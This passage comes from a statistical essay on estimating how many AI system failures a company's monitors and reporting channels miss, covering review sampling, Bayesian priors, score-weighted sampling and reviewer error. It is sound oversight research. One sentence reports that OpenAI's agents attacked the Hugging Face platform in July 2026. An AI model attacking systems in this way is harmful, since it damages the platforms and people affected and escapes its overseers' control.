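The entries marked impossible are cases where even reading every interaction would not be enough. If the channels caught three failures and a complete review found no others, a detection probability as low as 37% would still produce that result 5% of the time. A company needs at least five failures, all caught, to show a detection probability of 50%, and at least 29 to show 90%.

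Planning for a review that finds nothing is also risky. Suppose the channels catch 80% of failures in the running example, so the missed rate is 0.5 per 100,000. In 150,000 reviews, the company would find 0.75 missed failures on average and have only a 47% chance of finding none. So more than half the time, it would fail to show that its channels catch at least half of all failures, even though they catch 80%. To show this four times out of five, the channels would have to catch about 93%.

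The company can improve its chances by making the review large enough to allow for one missed failure. If the review finds exactly one, the 95% upper limit for μ is 4.74/m instead of 3/m, so meeting the same 50% target takes 237,000 reviews. If the channels catch 80% of failures, the chance of finding at most one missed failure in that many reviews is 67%.

### A limit that no method can beat

A method that used each result to decide what to read next might seem likely to need far fewer reviews. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved that the possible saving is limited. They consider any procedure that tries to certify that there are fewer than k missed failures, and they require two things of it. If there are k or more, it may issue the certificate with probability at most δ. If there are none, it must issue the certificate with probability at least 1 − β. When there is nothing to find, every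 such procedure has to read, on average, at least

(1 − β − δ)N₀/k

interactions, where N₀ is the number of unflagged ones. The procedure can choose what to read as it goes along, and it can read all the flagged interactions as well.

To prove the bound, suppose the reviewers read an average of T unflagged interactions in a log with no missed failures. If we then hide k failures at random places in that log, the chance that the reviewers read any of them is at most kT/N₀. If they read none, they see what they saw before and issue the same certificate, which is now false. The probability of a false certificate is therefore at least 1 − β − kT/N₀. This can't exceed δ, so T must be at least (1 − β − δ)N₀/k.

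A simple random sample that finds nothing needs about (N₀/k) × log(1/δ) reviews. With δ at 5%, the logarithm is about 3, which gives the rule of three again. In the running example, the simple sample takes about 148,000 reviews to rule out 201 or more missed failures, and so show that the channels caught at least half. The lower bound, with β at zero, is about 47,000. A better method could therefore save at most about two-thirds of the reviews, and nobody has shown that one could save that many. Both numbers are proportional to N₀/k, so ruling out half as many missed failures takes twice as many reviews.

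The bound holds for procedures that must be right no matter which interactions contain the failures. Risk scores can reduce the work further only to the extent that failures concentrate among high-scoring interactions. The proof also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes and covers only the case where no failures were missed.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees hold only if the company finalizes the monitor before it looks at the review results. A company could easily break this condition. If engineers retrain the monitor on the eight missed failures, the new version will probably flag all eight, and the old sample will seem to show perfect detection. The engineers need a fresh sample to measure the new version.

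Testing several versions that the company fixed in advance requires much less reviewing. To test ten alert thresholds with 95% confidence in all ten results together, the company can allow each an error probability of 0.5% instead of 5%. This raises the number of clean reviews needed for a 1% limit from 299 to 528 per threshold. The same random sample can be used for all ten if it contains enough unflagged interactions at each threshold.

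### Adding prior knowledge

A company may know something about its failure rate or its channels before the review, perhaps from an earlier product. A Bayesian analysis expresses such knowledge as a prior, which is a probability distribution over the unknown quantities, and then updates it with the data. One choice of prior makes the mathematics very simple. Let θ follow a gamma distribution with shape a + d and rate b, which has mean (a + d)/b. Let s independently follow a beta distribution with parameters a and d, which has mean a/(a + d). Their joint density is proportional to

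θ^(a+d−1) e^(−bθ) × s^(a−1) (1 − s)^(d−1).

Now rewrite this in terms of the reported rate ρ = θs and the missed rate μ = θ(1 − s). The change of variables divides the density by θ, and all the remaining powers of θ cancel. What is left is proportional to

ρ^(a−1) e^(−bρ) × μ^(d−1) e^(−bμ).

The first factor contains only ρ and the second only μ, so the two rates are independent. The reported rate follows a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b, and the missed rate follows one with shape d and rate b.

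The data separate in the same way. In the model that Stoner and colleagues used for tuberculosis, the true count follows a Poisson distribution and each case has the same independent chance of reaching the record. The reported and unreported counts are then Poisson counts as well, with means Nρ and Nμ in our notation. A gamma prior is easy to update with a Poisson count. As Gentile and Sambucini (2023), in *Exact sample size determination for a single Poisson random sample*, set out, we add the count to the shape and the number of units observed to the rate. The results are

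ρ given the reports: Gamma(a + y, b + N)

μ given the review: Gamma(d + x, b + m).

The number of reports, y, does not appear in the second line, so under this prior only the review can change the company's beliefs about the missed rate. Those beliefs are the same whether the company receives 200 reports or 20,000. The prior acts like an earlier review of b interactions that found d missed failures. The updated mean is an average of the prior mean and the review's estimate, with weights b and m, so the new review counts for more than the prior once m exceeds b.

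For example, suppose a and d are both 2.5 and b is 50,000. The company then expects 10 failures per 100,000 interactions and thinks its channels are equally likely to catch more or less than half of them. Its expected missed rate is 5 per 100,000, with a relative uncertainty (standard deviation divided by mean) of 1/√2.5, or 63%.

With 200 reports in 10 million interactions, ρ is about 2 per 100,000 rather than the 5 the company had expected. The company now expects a total failure rate of 7 per 100,000 instead of 10, but it still expects a missed rate of 5, with the same 63% uncertainty. At this point, s could be anywhere from about 14% to 71%.

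Then the company reviews 100,000 unflagged interactions and finds eight failures. The distribution for the missed rate now has shape 10.5 and rate 150,000, so its mean is 7 per 100,000 and its relative uncertainty is 1/√10.5, or 31%. The 95% interval for s shrinks to about 14% to 37%, compared with 11% to 34% without a prior. The prior still has some influence because it counts for half as much as the review.

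Under this prior, a review of m interactions multiplies the variance of μ by b/(b + m), on average over the results that the company expects. Halving the standard deviation means dividing the variance by four, which requires m = 3b, or 150,000 interactions in the example.

ρ and μ are independent under this prior because it ties the shape of θ's distribution to the two parameters of s's distribution. Under other priors, the reports can raise or lower the estimated missed rate, depending on what the prior assumes about θ and s. Suppose the company expected 200 reports and 800 missed failures but received 400 reports. If it were certain that its channels catch 20% of failures, it would conclude that they missed 1,600. If it were certain that there were 1,000 failures, perhaps because it trusted a forecast made before release, it would conclude that they missed 600. Under the gamma-beta prior,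 it would still expect 800. In general, receiving more reports than expected raises the estimated missed rate when the prior is firmer about s than in this special case, and lowers it when the prior is firmer about θ.

Statisticians have studied how to choose a sample size for underreported counts under more general priors. Gentile and Sambucini report that Stamey and co-workers used the average coverage criterion in 2004. The analyst fixes the width of the interval and finds the smallest sample whose interval contains the true rate with, say, 95% probability, averaged over the data that the prior predicts. The general case needs simulation. Stamey, Young and Bratcher (2006), in *Bayesian sample-size determination for one and two Poisson rate parameters*, also calculated sample sizes for the difference between two rates and for their ratio, which a company would need in order to compare two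 versions of a system.

When the detection probability is uncertain, enlarging the sample may never give the desired precision. Rahme, Joseph and Gyorkos (2000), in *Bayesian sample size determination for estimating binomial parameters*, show this for a planned survey of infection with the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* among pregnant women in Quebec. The researchers wanted a 95% interval ten percentage points wide. If they had known the blood test's error rates exactly, 309 women would have been enough. But they had to estimate those rates from an earlier study of 68 infected and 22 uninfected women, and allowing for that uncertainty raised the number to about 580. With another reasonable prior based on the same 90 women, even 2,000 were too few. Past a certain point, testing more women adds almost no information about how often the test is wrong, just as a company that collects more flags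 without more review learns almost nothing further about how often its flagging is wrong.

### Borrowing a detection probability

Stoner and colleagues based their prior for s on the World Health Organization's three national estimates for Brazil, which had wide intervals (78% to 100% for 2012). They combined the estimates into a normal distribution for the log odds of detection, with a mean of 2 (corresponding to a detection probability of 88%) and a standard deviation of 0.4.

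Before using this prior, they tested the method on simulated data where they knew the truth. The prediction intervals for the true counts were reliable unless the prior was both narrow and wrong. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the prior mean could be off by only about 0.5 before the intervals contained the true counts less often than they should. In terms of probability, a prior centred on 88% would give unreliable intervals if the real figure was below about 82%. They therefore widened the standard deviation to 0.6, which puts 95% of the prior between about 70% and 96%. With this prior, their estimates suggested that tens of thousands of cases may have gone unreported each year.

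Accurate outside information can improve estimates a great deal. Brennan and colleagues tested their model on diabetes visits by giving it only the inpatient visits and comparing its estimates with the full record. They scored each model by AIC, a measure of fit in which lower is better. A model fitted to the full record scored 450, their model with priors and constraints scored 749, and a model that treated the inpatient visits as the full record scored 37,400.

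With the prior from Brazil, however, the company in the running example would put the number of failures between about 210 and 290, below the 1,000 estimated from the review. Stoner and colleagues found in simulations that a narrower prior and more data points known to be complete both reduced the uncertainty, but that the complete data reduced it more. They also consider a validation study less subjective than a prior, depending on the quality and quantity of the study's data.

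### Failures that come in clusters

The calculations so far treat failures as independent, but they often come in groups. One user may repeatedly make a request that the system handles badly, or an update may break a particular task for a day.

Clustering of missed failures does little harm if reviewers draw single interactions at random from the whole log. The number of missed failures they can expect to find, and how much that number varies between draws, depend on how many the log contains, not on where they are. Clustering matters slightly more if the company wants to know the underlying rate, because the log might have contained a few more or fewer groups. If missed failures come in groups of four and reviewers read 1% of the traffic, two failures from the same group will rarely both be in the sample, so the variance of the number found rises by only 3%.

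The cost is much higher if reviewers draw whole users. They may want to, since it is quicker to read 20 conversations by one person than 20 by different people. Survey statisticians measure the loss by the design effect, the factor by which the variance grows and by which m must grow to make up for it. It is

1 + (n − 1)r,

where n is the number of interactions read per user and r is the correlation between interactions by the same user. For rare failures, r is roughly the chance that a second interaction by a user is a missed failure, given that the first one is. If reviewers read 20 interactions per user and every affected user has four missed failures among them, r is 3/19 and the design effect is 4. The 128,000 reviews needed for a relative standard error of 25% become 512,000. Reading whole users is then worthwhile only if it cuts the cost of a review to less than a quarter.

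In that case, eight missed failures would come from only two affected users, and the relative standard error of μ would be 71% instead of 35%. The upper limit from the rule of three rises by the same factor of four. If reviewers read 20 interactions from each of 5,000 users and find no missed failures, they can conclude that fewer than 3 in 5,000 users are affected. If each affected user has four missed failures in 20 interactions, the missed rate could be as high as 12 per 100,000, compared with 3 per 100,000 if the reviewers had drawn 100,000 interactions independently. The lower bound on s falls from 40% to 14%.

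Clusters also make y, the number of reports, less reliable than it looks, because y covers all traffic and so includes whole clusters. If the 200 reports came in clusters of four, they would be as informative as 50 independent reports. Their contribution to the variance of the log odds would rise from 0.005 to 0.02, which is still small compared with the 0.125 from the eight missed failures.

Imperfect detection does not remove this extra variation. Stoner and colleagues point out that if true counts follow a negative binomial distribution, which varies more than the Poisson, the reported counts do too, with the same dispersion parameter. Brennan and colleagues use a Poisson model and leave extra variation to future work. The simplest precaution for a company is to sample interactions individually and to publish, along with x, the number of different users behind the missed failures.

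## Reviewing high-risk interactions more often

In the running example, reviewers read 100,000 unflagged interactions to find eight missed failures. They would find more with score-weighted sampling, which selects suspicious interactions more often. If the company records each interaction's chance of being selected, it can still estimate the missed rate, μ, for all traffic.

### Drawing by score and weighting the finds

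The company first gives every unflagged interaction a risk score, for example from a classifier trained to recognise failures. It turns each score into a chance of review, π, which rises with the score, and stores that chance. Software then draws interactions at random with those chances. Each missed failure that reviewers find counts as 1/π failures, so a find that had a 1 in 6 chance of review counts as six and a find that had a 1 in 119 chance counts as 119. Adding these up and dividing by the number of unflagged interactions, N₀, gives the estimate:

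μ̂ = (1/N₀) × Σ 1/πᵢ, summed over the finds.

A missed failure that has probability π of being reviewed adds 1/π to the sum if it is reviewed and nothing if it isn't, so on average it adds one. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the score is poor. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, make the same point about measuring the recall of social media moderation. A bad classifier can increase the number of posts that people have to label, but it can't bias the result, because people make the final decision.

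The argument fails for any interaction with no chance of review, so the company needs a minimum π above zero. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) recommends a minimum review rate within each segment, such as each language, task type or customer tier, because an adequate overall rate can hide segments that reviewers effectively skip.

The floor should not be tiny either. If the draws are independent, the variance of μ̂ is

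(1/N₀²) × Σ (1/πᵢ − 1), summed over all missed failures, found or not.

A missed failure with a one-in-a-million chance of review adds almost a million to this sum. Most samples would not include it, and in the rare sample that did, it would dominate the estimate. A cautious company could choose half its reviews by simple random sampling and the other half according to score. Every interaction would then have at least half the chance of review that it would have in a simple random sample of the full size, so a misleading score could at most roughly double the variance.

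### Why reading only the top scores is not enough

Suppose 80% of the 800 missed failures in the running example are among the 1% of unflagged interactions with the highest scores. Reviewers who read all 100,000 of those interactions would find 640 failures, compared with about eight in a random sample of the same size. But, as with any targeted search, they would not learn whether the other 9.9 million interactions contain 160 missed failures, as in this example, or 16,000.

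Facebook (2021) acknowledged a similar gap in its figures on hate speech. The share of removed hate speech that its software found before any user reported it rose from 23.6% to over 97%, but Facebook pointed out that this rate does not measure what the company misses. For that, it relies on prevalence, an estimate of how often users see violating content.

Using a model's own confidence as the risk score has the same weakness. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, warn that reviewing mostly low-confidence answers under-represents the errors a model makes confidently. They use confidence only to sort answers into groups, then review a random sample from every group.

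### How to divide 100,000 reviews

The simplest version of score-weighted sampling splits the unflagged traffic into two groups, the top 1% by score and the rest. Let W be a group's share of the unflagged traffic, S the standard deviation within it (counting each interaction as 1 if it is a missed failure and 0 if not), and n the number of reviews it gets. The variance of μ̂ is the sum of W²S²/n over the groups. One extra review in a group lowers this sum by about W²S²/n². If this reduction is larger in one group, moving a review there from the other lowers the variance, so at the best split the reductions are equal and n is proportional to W × S. This rule, which Neyman published in 1934, is called Neyman allocation, and it is the same rule used earlier to divide reviews between flagged and unflagged interactions.

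| | Top 1% by score | Other 99% | All unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions | 100,000 | 9.9 million | 10 million |
| Missed failures | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Missed failures per 100,000 | 640 | 1.6 | 8 |
| Best split of 100,000 reviews | 16,700 | 83,300 | 100,000 |
| Expected finds | 107 | 1.3 | 108 |
| Missed failures that each find represents | 6 | 119 | |
| Share of the variance | 17% | 83% | 100% |

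Most of the reviews still go to the low-scoring group. A top-scoring interaction is about 400 times as likely as a low-scoring one to contain a missed failure, but it should be only about 20 times as likely to be reviewed. Review rates should be proportional to each group's standard deviation, which for rare failures is close to the square root of the failure rate.

With this split, the variance of μ̂ is 3.5 times smaller than with a simple random sample of the same size. To estimate μ with a relative standard error of 25%, the company would need about 57,000 reviews instead of 200,000.

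A better split can't raise the gain much further. Suppose the company knew the exact number of missed failures in the top group and spent all 100,000 reviews on the rest. The rest contains a fifth of the missed failures, so the variance would still be about a fifth of its value under simple random sampling. The gain can't exceed about 1 divided by the share of missed failures that the score ranks as low risk. If the top 1% contained half of the missed failures, the limit would be 2 and the best split would achieve 1.7. If it contained 95%, the limit would be 20 and the best split would achieve 9.8.

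If the monitor that raised the flags also supplies the score, it will probably give low scores to the kinds of failure it does not detect. A separately trained classifier is more likely to rank those failures high.

Neyman allocation also achieves little when failures are common. Choi and colleagues simulated reviews of GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice test, about a fifth of which were wrong. With 200 reviews, the typical error of the estimated accuracy was 2.46 percentage points when they divided the reviews in proportion to group size and 2.41 with ideal Neyman allocation. Giving every group the same number of reviews raised the error to 4.56 points, because too many reviews went to tiny groups.

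### One or two finds among the low scores

In the example, 83% of the variance comes from a group where reviewers find 1.3 failures on average, each of which counts as 119 missed failures in the estimate. About a quarter of the time, they will find none in that group, and the estimate will be around 640 missed failures instead of 800. The usual formula also assigns no uncertainty to a group with no finds, so the 95% interval for μ will then typically run from 5.2 to 7.6 per 100,000 and exclude the true value, 8. The 107 finds in the top group make the interval look trustworthy, but they give no information about failures among interactions with low scores.

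A safer method is to calculate an upper limit for each group and add the two. With no failures found in 83,300 reviews, the exact 97.5% limit for the low-scoring group corresponds to 4.4 missed failures per 100,000 unflagged interactions. Adding the 7.6 from the top group gives 12 per 100,000, so the company can be at least 95% confident that μ is below 12 per 100,000. Finding eight failures in a simple random sample would have given a limit of 15.8, so the score still helps, but by less than the factor of 3.5 suggests.

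The example assumed that the score ranks 80% of missed failures high. A company can't know this share until it has reviewed low-scoring interactions, and its estimate will also depend on one or two finds.

On Facebook and Instagram, Meta samples views more heavily where violations are more likely, such as in Groups if violations are more common there than in Feed. For very rare violations, it still doesn't find enough cases to estimate the rate, so it publishes only an upper limit on it.

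### How strongly to favour high scores

If a team judges a review by how many failures it finds, it would review too many high-scoring interactions. The table shows how the results in the example change as more of the 100,000 reviews go to the top 1%.

| Reviews in the top 1% | Expected finds | Variance compared with simple random sampling | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | 1.0 | 100,000 |
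| 16,700 | 108 | 0.29 | 85,000 |
| 50,000 | 321 | 0.41 | 51,000 |
| 90,000 | 576 | 2.0 | 10,000 |

With 90,000 reviews in the high-scoring group, reviewers find 72 times as many failures as a simple random sample would, but the estimate has twice the variance. Only 10,000 reviews are left for the low-scoring group, and reviewers would usually find no failures in them.

The last column gives the statistician Leslie Kish's effective sample size, a standard warning of lost precision. It is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, where each reviewed interaction has weight 1/π. It shows how many equally weighted reviews would give the same precision if the score had nothing to do with failures. At the best split it is 85,000, so the company would waste 15% of its reviews if the score turned out to be worthless, which is a small loss compared with a possible 3.5-fold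 gain. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which simulates audits of outsourced model training, also found that when tampering left no trace in the signals that guided the sampling, favouring suspicious steps took more checks than sampling uniformly.

A company can use more than two groups, or give each interaction its own chance of review. *Optimal two-phase sampling designs for generalized raking estimators* (2025) notes that the best group boundaries are those for which Neyman's rule assigns every group the same number of reviews. By that standard, the low-scoring 99% is too broad, and splitting it would help if the score still separates riskier from safer interactions within it. If each interaction has its own chance of review, π, that chance should ideally be proportional to the square root of the interaction's probability of failure. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) points out that using raw scores as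 that probability assumes perfect calibration, which many neural networks lack, especially those trained on rare categories.

### Savings in comment moderation

Wei and colleagues tested grouping by score on 1.7 million comments from news sites, each already labelled as toxic or not by at least ten people. They built a crude filter from ten keywords, which caught about a third of the toxic comments. Of the comments it let through, 4.1% were toxic. They then trained a separate classifier to score the remaining comments and measured how many labels they needed to estimate the 4.1% rate to within a fifth of its value. The best designs needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling, while the worst did not reduce the number needed.

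They calculated that grouping by score would reduce labeling less on real moderation data, cutting the number of labels by 15% to 42% for six Reddit communities. Their estimates of recall ranged from 10% in a politics community to 84% in a legal advice community.

The published intervals around those estimates look too narrow. For the legal-advice community, the interval is 81% to 86%, but the estimate comes from a review of 400 comments, six of which (1.5%) were violations the moderators had missed. An exact Poisson interval for a count of six would put recall between about 70% and 93%.

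### Pinterest's daily samples

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of score-weighted sampling in regular use. It describes a system that Pinterest has run every day for over a year to estimate prevalence, the share of views that went to content breaking a given policy. Prevalence excludes content that Pinterest removes before anyone sees it, so it resembles the missed rate μ more than the true failure rate θ.

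Each day the system gives every item that users viewed a weight of

views^ν × (score^γ + ε),

where the score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponent ν controls how strongly the draw favours widely seen items, γ controls how strongly it favours high scores, and ε is the floor. Pinterest sets both exponents to 1. New items often have no score yet, and they get a stand-in such as the day's median so that they stay in the pool.

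To draw the sample, the system picks a random number U between 0 and 1 for each item, computes −log(U)/weight, and keeps the m items with the smallest results. Items with larger weights tend to have smaller results, so they are more likely to be selected. The system can do this in a single pass without holding tens of millions of items in memory. It then divides each sampled item's views by the item's chance of selection. Prevalence is the total of these figures for the violating items divided by the total for the whole sample. Because the system also stores where the views came from, it can use the same sample to estimate prevalence by country, by part of the app and by age of content.

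A large language model labels the sampled items, following a policy description that Pinterest's specialists have reviewed. Staff launch a new measure only if the differences between the model's labels and majority votes of three human reviewers are within set limits. After launch, people check a random part of the daily sample. In two policy areas, majority votes of three model calls scored 1.8 and 0.6 points below a single trained reviewer on F1, which combines precision and recall. Dobi and colleagues estimate that each label costs about 95% less than human review, which makes large daily samples affordable.

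The paper's three policy areas use 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 labels a day. With the same number of labels, weighting by score raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 over sampling by views alone. A sample can contain far more failures and still give a worse estimate, as the earlier table shows, so these factors don't measure gains in precision.

The paper measures precision in a simulation of 300,000 invented items, 0.5% of them violations. With 10,000 draws, raising γ from 0 to 1 made the 95% interval about 46% narrower. Pinterest would need about 3.4 times as many draws to get the same precision at γ = 0, which ignores the score. Raising γ to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15% but cut the effective sample size to 8% of the number of draws. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide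 as at γ = 1 and about 1.6 times as wide as at γ = 0. Dobi and colleagues therefore advise using the smallest γ that finds enough violations.

Pinterest also tested what happens as a score becomes outdated, by making it worse at separating violations from other content while keeping the items and labels fixed. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, but the interval widened by 27% with moderate deterioration and by 63% with severe deterioration. The effective sample size barely changed because it depends on the weights, not on how many violations are found. Pinterest therefore monitors the number of violations found as well.

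Across policy areas, estimated prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. If users reported the same share of violations in every area, reports would rise and fall with prevalence, so the weak correlation suggests that the share varies. Noise in either measure would also weaken the correlation. Dobi and colleagues point out that some users do not report content they were looking for, and that rare violations produce few reports.

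All five authors work at Pinterest, and the company withholds the actual prevalence figures. Outsiders can rerun the simulation, but they can't check the live system's results or work out what share of violations Pinterest's routine channels catch. The simulated population is also easier than many AI deployments would be, because its violations are about 60 times as common as the missed failures in the running example. At γ = 1, 10,000 draws contain about 190 violations.

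Pinterest uses AI tools to measure prevalence, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that Meta was starting to do so too.

### Using a pilot to decide where to look next

A company can estimate the standard deviations that Neyman's rule requires from a small pilot, then use them to divide the remaining reviews. *Optimum Allocation for Adaptive Multi-Wave Sampling in R* (2021) credits McIsaac and Cook with proposing in 2015 to sample in waves and recalculate the split after each one. The final estimate uses the reviews from every wave, so the pilot doesn't require extra reviews. In principle the company could recalculate after every review, but two waves are much easier to organise.

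A pilot can also show whether flagged or unflagged interactions should get more of the remaining reviews. Suppose a monitor flags one million of ten million interactions, too many to confirm them all, and the other nine million contain 8 missed failures per 100,000. To estimate θ, Neyman's rule would assign 64% of the reviews to flagged interactions if 2% of them are real failures, but only 28% if 0.1% are. A pilot review of 500 flagged interactions would usually be enough to distinguish these two cases.

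Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used two-stage reviewing to study how much more remote jobs pay. A language model had labelled 35,618 job postings as remote or not. Judging by their text, about 95% of the postings it labelled remote were correct, so reviewing only those would have made the model look accurate. But it had missed 55% of the postings that employers had marked as remote. A pilot review of 350 postings, some labelled remote and some not, found 62 misses and 8 false positives, or about 22 misses per false positive when weighted to represent all postings. Farahat calculated that the misses caused 91% of the error in the estimated pay gap (90% interval: 58% to 99%) and concluded that the next reviews should be of postings the model had not labelled remote.

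The same pilot produced a different result when the label was improved to also count postings whose only location was "United States" as remote. Misses then caused about half the error, and Farahat's method split the next reviews between both groups. Farahat was estimating a pay gap, so these percentages do not apply to estimates of s or θ, but they show that the best way to allocate the second wave of reviews can change when the classifier changes.

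Farahat also reports how much his results depended on the largest group, 28,500 postings that the model had not flagged and that contained no keyword for remote work. At first, each posting that readers checked in this group represented about 300 others. They had found no remote jobs, but the rate could still have been as high as 3.3%, enough to change his results noticeably. Once they had checked a total of 336 postings and still found no remote jobs, the upper limit on the rate fell to 0.9%.

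When a pilot finds no failures in a group, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the group would get no further reviews under Neyman's rule. Farahat instead assumes the highest failure rate that the rule of three allows. Wei and colleagues get a similar effect by adding one imaginary violation and one imaginary sound comment to each group's pilot results.

In the running example, suppose a pilot covers 5,000 interactions from the top-scoring 1% and 5,000 from the rest. It will find about 32 missed failures in the top group and, 92% of the time, none in the low-scoring group. If finding none is taken to mean that the low-scoring group has no missed failures, the remaining 90,000 reviews would all go to the top group, and the final estimate would have four times the variance of a simple random sample. With the rule-of-three assumption, all 90,000 go to the low-scoring group, and the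 variance is 2.7 times smaller than that of a simple random sample.

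## Errors by reviewers and changes in the detection probability

The estimates so far assume that reviewers make no mistakes. To drop this assumption, let q be the reviewer sensitivity, the chance that the review recognises a real failure, and f the false positive rate, the chance that it calls a sound interaction a failure. On average, reviewers will then label this share of the unflagged interactions as failures:

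qμ + f(1 − μ),

or about qμ + f when failures are rare. The table applies this to the running example, where the 200 confirmed reports are all real and reviewers read 100,000 unflagged interactions.

| Reviewers | Expected finds | Estimated θ, per 100,000 | Estimated s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make no mistakes | 8 | 10 | 20% |
| Recognise 70% of failures | 5.6 | 7.6 | 26% |
| Call 1 in 10,000 sound interactions a failure | 18 | 20 | 10% |
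| Make both kinds of mistake | 15.6 | 17.6 | 11% |

A reviewer who misses three in ten failures makes the channels look somewhat better than they are. Wrongly flagging just 1 in 10,000 sound interactions distorts the results more. It doubles the estimated failure rate, and ten of the 18 failures the reviewer reports are false positives.

### False alarms are cheaper to fix than misses

A more careful second reading of all 18 finds will remove most of the false ones and adds almost no work to the 100,000 reviews, but it can also remove real failures. If two reviewers each recognise 70% of failures independently and a find counts only when both agree, only 49% of real failures are counted. It is safer to have the two reviewers settle disagreements together, using the full logs and the written definition.

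Measuring q is much harder because the failures that reviewers missed are among the interactions they passed as sound. If q is 70%, the sample of 100,000 contains about 2.4 missed failures. Even a second team that made no mistakes would have to read about 42,000 passed interactions for each missed failure it found. The company would again be searching for rare failures, now about three times as rare as before. It can avoid this search by planting known failures, but that measures how well reviewers find planted failures, which may differ from how well they find real ones.

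### People miss rare targets more often

Reviewers will probably miss fewer failures in a test where half the transcripts contain one than in a real review, where failures are rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Other experimenters later let people correct their last answer and found that people could catch their own mistakes. Some of the misses therefore seem to come from answering too quickly, and a review tool that lets people go back might prevent them.

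*The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search luggage for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The missed failures in the running example have a rate of 0.008%, which makes them nearly 20 times rarer than items at the 0.15% threshold. If reviewers recognised only 27% of these failures, they would find about two instead of eight, and the company would estimate s to be 48%.

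Professionals miss rare targets too. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that researchers inserted 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal breast screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, the research team suggests that about half of the cancers missed in screening may be overlooked because cancer is rare, not because the image was bad or the radiologist careless.

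All of these people were searching images, and reading transcripts may be different. Still, the same problem could arise in score-weighted sampling if reviewers read the high-scoring interactions as one batch and the low-scoring ones as another. They would soon learn that the second batch contains almost no failures, and their sensitivity may drop in the group where each failure found adds most to the estimate. A company can avoid this by mixing the two groups and hiding the scores.

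### Several reviewers

Suppose two reviewers separately read all 100,000 interactions, and each recognises 70% of the eight missed failures. If their misses are independent, each finds 5.6 failures on average, of which the other also finds 3.9. This overlap gives their sensitivity, because 3.9 is 70% of 5.6.

Latent class models extend this reasoning to more reviewers. They treat whether each interaction contains a failure as unobserved, and estimate the failure rate and error rates that best explain how often each pattern of verdicts occurs. Three reviewers can produce eight patterns, whose shares must add up to one, so the data provide seven independent numbers. That is just enough to estimate seven unknowns: the failure rate, and each reviewer's sensitivity and false positive rate. Two reviewers provide three numbers for five unknowns, which is enough only if a joint check of every find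 has already removed the false positives.

Like reclassification sampling, the standard model assumes that reviewers' errors are independent once we know whether an interaction is a failure. But some failures are harder to see than others. Suppose five of the eight failures are so obvious that both reviewers always see them, while each reviewer has only a 20% chance of recognising each of the other three. Each reviewer still finds 5.6 on average, but they now have 5.1 in common. The model would put their sensitivity at 91% instead of 70%, and the number of failures in the sample at about six instead of eight. With three reviewers, the model has as many unknowns as the data have independent numbers, so the data can't be used to detect the mistake. A fourth reviewer adds eight numbers and only two unknowns, which allows a partial check.

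Asking one person to read everything twice has the same weakness. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people searched the same displays twice. In one comparison, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected if their errors were independent.

AI reviewers also tend to miss the same defects repeatedly. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had AI auditors read short programs written by another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. All the programs had passed a set of visible tests, but 110 failed hidden tests and were counted as defective. The main auditor, which came from a different company than Claude Haiku 4.5, caught 10.7% of the defective programs in one reading and 30.0% in eight. If each reading had independently had a 10.7% chance of catching each defect, eight readings would have caught about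 60%.

Using different models helped, but many defects still went undetected. After 20 readings by three families of auditors, 57 of the 110 defective programs had never been flagged. After 40 readings by six families, 32 had still never been flagged.

The extra readings also raised more false alarms. Eight readings by the main auditor flagged 16% of correct programs, and the 20 pooled readings flagged 36%. At the 16% rate, people would have to check about 16,000 false alarms in a review of 100,000 interactions.

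More careful reading could not have caught all of the missed defects. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of the 57 cases, the written specification did not determine what the program should have done. A vague definition of failure would cause the same problem in a deployment, because reviewers can't reliably recognise a failure if the definition doesn't make clear whether it counts as one. Dong tested his own auditing system on coding exercises from which the visible tests had removed the easier defects, so the 30% is weak evidence of how well AI reviewers would do on deployed traffic.

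### Correcting for known error rates

Companies and investigators increasingly use AI to read what people can't get through. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had about 1,300 transcripts to read, often millions of tokens long. They used AI for the analysis, which cost roughly $400,000, but still had doubts about its reliability (Hall and Thompson, 2026, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*).

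If we know a reviewer's error rates, we can solve the formula at the start of this section for the true rate. This is the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and it works for human and AI reviewers alike:

μ̂ = (x/m − f)/(q − f).

When reviewers in the running example make both kinds of mistake, the formula gives (15.6 − 10)/0.7 = 8 missed failures per 100,000, which is correct.

The correction works only if f is known very precisely. If the company believed that f was 5 per 100,000 instead of 10, it would estimate 15 missed failures per 100,000, and if it believed f was 16, the estimate would be negative. Estimating f with a relative standard error of 20% takes about 25 false positives, so reviewers would have to read about 250,000 interactions already known to be sound. Checking the failures that reviewers report takes far less work. After the false ones are removed, the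 correction is a division by q, and a rough value of q is enough. Measuring q on 21 known failures would give a standard error of ten percentage points, which would raise the relative standard error of μ̂ only from 42% to 45%. However, those 21 failures must resemble the ones that the channels miss.

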